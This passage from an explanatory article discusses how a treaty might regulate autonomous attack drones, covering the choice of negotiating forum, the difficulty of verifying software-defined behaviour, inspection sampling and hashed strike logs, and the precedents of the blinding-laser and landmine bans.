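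This route is harder than the count suggests, because supporting a draft is easier than voting to convene a conference over American objections. Under Article 8, states must also adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so an objector could try to restore the veto when a protocol comes up for adoption.

A separate treaty would avoid that problem. States made the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW after talks inside it had produced less than they wanted. The coalition says that starting matters more than the choice of forum, and that willing states should go ahead without the others. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain and China also wanted to keep the work inside the CCW.

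The main objection is that such a treaty would bind the wrong states. If neither Russia nor Ukraine joined, it would not forbid any drones in their war. Supporters can reply that treaties also influence governments that don't join and companies that sell to members. If 30 European countries refused to buy a drone with an unsupervised hunting mode, its maker would have a reason to remove the mode. That influence is plausible, but it would be much weaker on a company whose only customer is an army at war.

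In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that a treaty is not the only worthwhile result, because political declarations and guidance on existing law can also influence behaviour and prepare the way for binding rules. For small drones, a declaration could include a shared test for how well operators reject wrong proposals, or a standard instruction to abort when a person comes close. Armies could adopt either without waiting until 2028. But a government could abandon the practice if jamming made it inconvenient, which is when the rule would matter.

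### Whether anyone could verify the rules

An inspector can't tell by looking at a Hornet whether it will wait for an operator to approve a target. A software update or a change of setting could make a compliant aircraft violate a treaty without any change to its camera or computer, both of which have civilian uses.

Wreckage can help investigators if they are as lucky as they were at Zaporizhzhia, where they found unencrypted code and no antenna. An army could hide the same attack by encrypting the memory and adding a cheap dummy antenna. Even readable code shows only what the drone could do. If the drone could both find and attack targets on its own and communicate with an operator, investigators could not tell from the code whether the operator had approved the strike.

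Chemical weapons inspectors can find traces of nerve agent in soil, but a missing approval leaves no residue.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty faced a similar difficulty. A Claymore mine fires steel balls in one direction, and the treaty allows a soldier to set it off with a switch but forbids the use of a tripwire. States accepted this distinction even though no inspector could tell from a mine in a warehouse how a soldier would use it. Violations may be harder to prove with drones, because a tripwire can sometimes be found afterward, whereas a software setting may be destroyed in the explosion.

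### Inspections, logs and investigations

Inspectors could examine a sample of a country's drones. If a fraction f of them contain forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one drone in 100 carries forbidden software, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding it. This holds only if inspectors can read the code and recognise a hunting mode. The result also applies only to the day of the visit, because a soldier could load different software from a memory card the next morning. Türkiye has already said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. An army at war would be even less willing to show its code to inspectors who might pass it to the enemy.

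Logs look more promising, at least for attacks that an operator approves. The impact destroys the drone's memory, but by then the video has reached the operator's screen. A recorder on the ground could save the time of approval, the last video frame before it, the operator's identity and the software version. Armies can handle that many records, since Ukraine's official total of video-confirmed strikes for 2025 averages about 2,250 a day.

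When a drone has no communications link, the best available record is the one made at launch. It could include the search area, time limit and target profile, which would let investigators establish what the commander had authorised, but not what the camera captured before impact.

An army could alter its logs after a disastrous strike, but cryptography could make such changes detectable. A standard program turns each log into a short string of characters, called a hash, and in practice nobody can change the log without changing the hash. If the army gave its hashes to an outside body every day, it could keep the logs secret and still prove later that it had not edited them. The army could still record false information or leave out a strike altogether. Investigators could look for omissions by comparing the number of logs with the strikes the other side had recorded.

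No one is currently required to do any of this. The December draft asked states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, so Russia would investigate its own strike on Zaporizhzhia. The draft included no requirement comparable to the annual public reports under the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Human Rights Watch notes that the final September report also does not mention traceability, which would let an investigator reconstruct why a weapon attacked.

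If a member's drone killed civilians, a treaty could require that member to produce a record of who or what had chosen the target, and treat failure to do so as a breach in itself. Investigators would then have to prove only that the drone belonged to that member, which they can often do from the wreckage. The rule would need exceptions because armies sometimes lose records under shellfire, and dishonest armies would exploit those exceptions.

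### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners would most like to repeat the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. The protocol has no inspectors, but the ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons bans and attributes full compliance partly to its adoption before any army had come to rely on the weapon. The ban was also narrow, and armies went on developing lasers to use against equipment.

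It is too late to ban autonomous drones in general before they are used, as states did with blinding lasers. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. A ban on drones that hunt people would be closer to the laser ban, because the public evidence of their use in Ukraine consists mainly of one developer's account. But armies have a stronger reason to want these drones than they had to want blinding lasers. They could use ordinary rifles against soldiers whom a laser might blind, but they would have no equally cheap replacement for a drone that is forbidden to search for soldiers once it is jammed.

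Landmines are the better comparison for a weapon that armies already use. States first restricted them in 1980 and 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and self-destruction. Most states then concluded that these rules did not protect civilians enough, and banned anti-personnel mines completely in 1997. The number of victims fell greatly afterwards, according to the ICRC, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty without the largest military powers can therefore save many lives, mainly where its members would otherwise have used the weapon.

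Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty. All five gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. ThePrint, an Indian news site, attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. These democracies had felt safe enough to keep the ban until they thought they might have to fight. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but few of them face a possible Russian invasion.

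Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine, which could not withdraw in time, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text contains no provision for suspension. A drone treaty could include the same wartime clause, but a government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore it in the same way.
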